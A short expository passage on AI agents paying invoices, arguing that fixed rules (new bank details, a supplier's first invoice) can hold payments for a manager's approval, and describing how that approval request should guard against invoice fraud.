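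The duty to stop and ask transfers least well from human employees to AI agents when it depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong. A program can take over much of that duty by holding every payment that meets a fixed condition, such as new bank details or a supplier's first invoice. If 10 of the day's 1,000 invoices have new bank details, the manager has time to phone all 10 suppliers. The request for her approval should show the old and new account numbers side by side and give the supplier's phone number from the company's own records, because a fraudulent invoice may list the fraudster's number.
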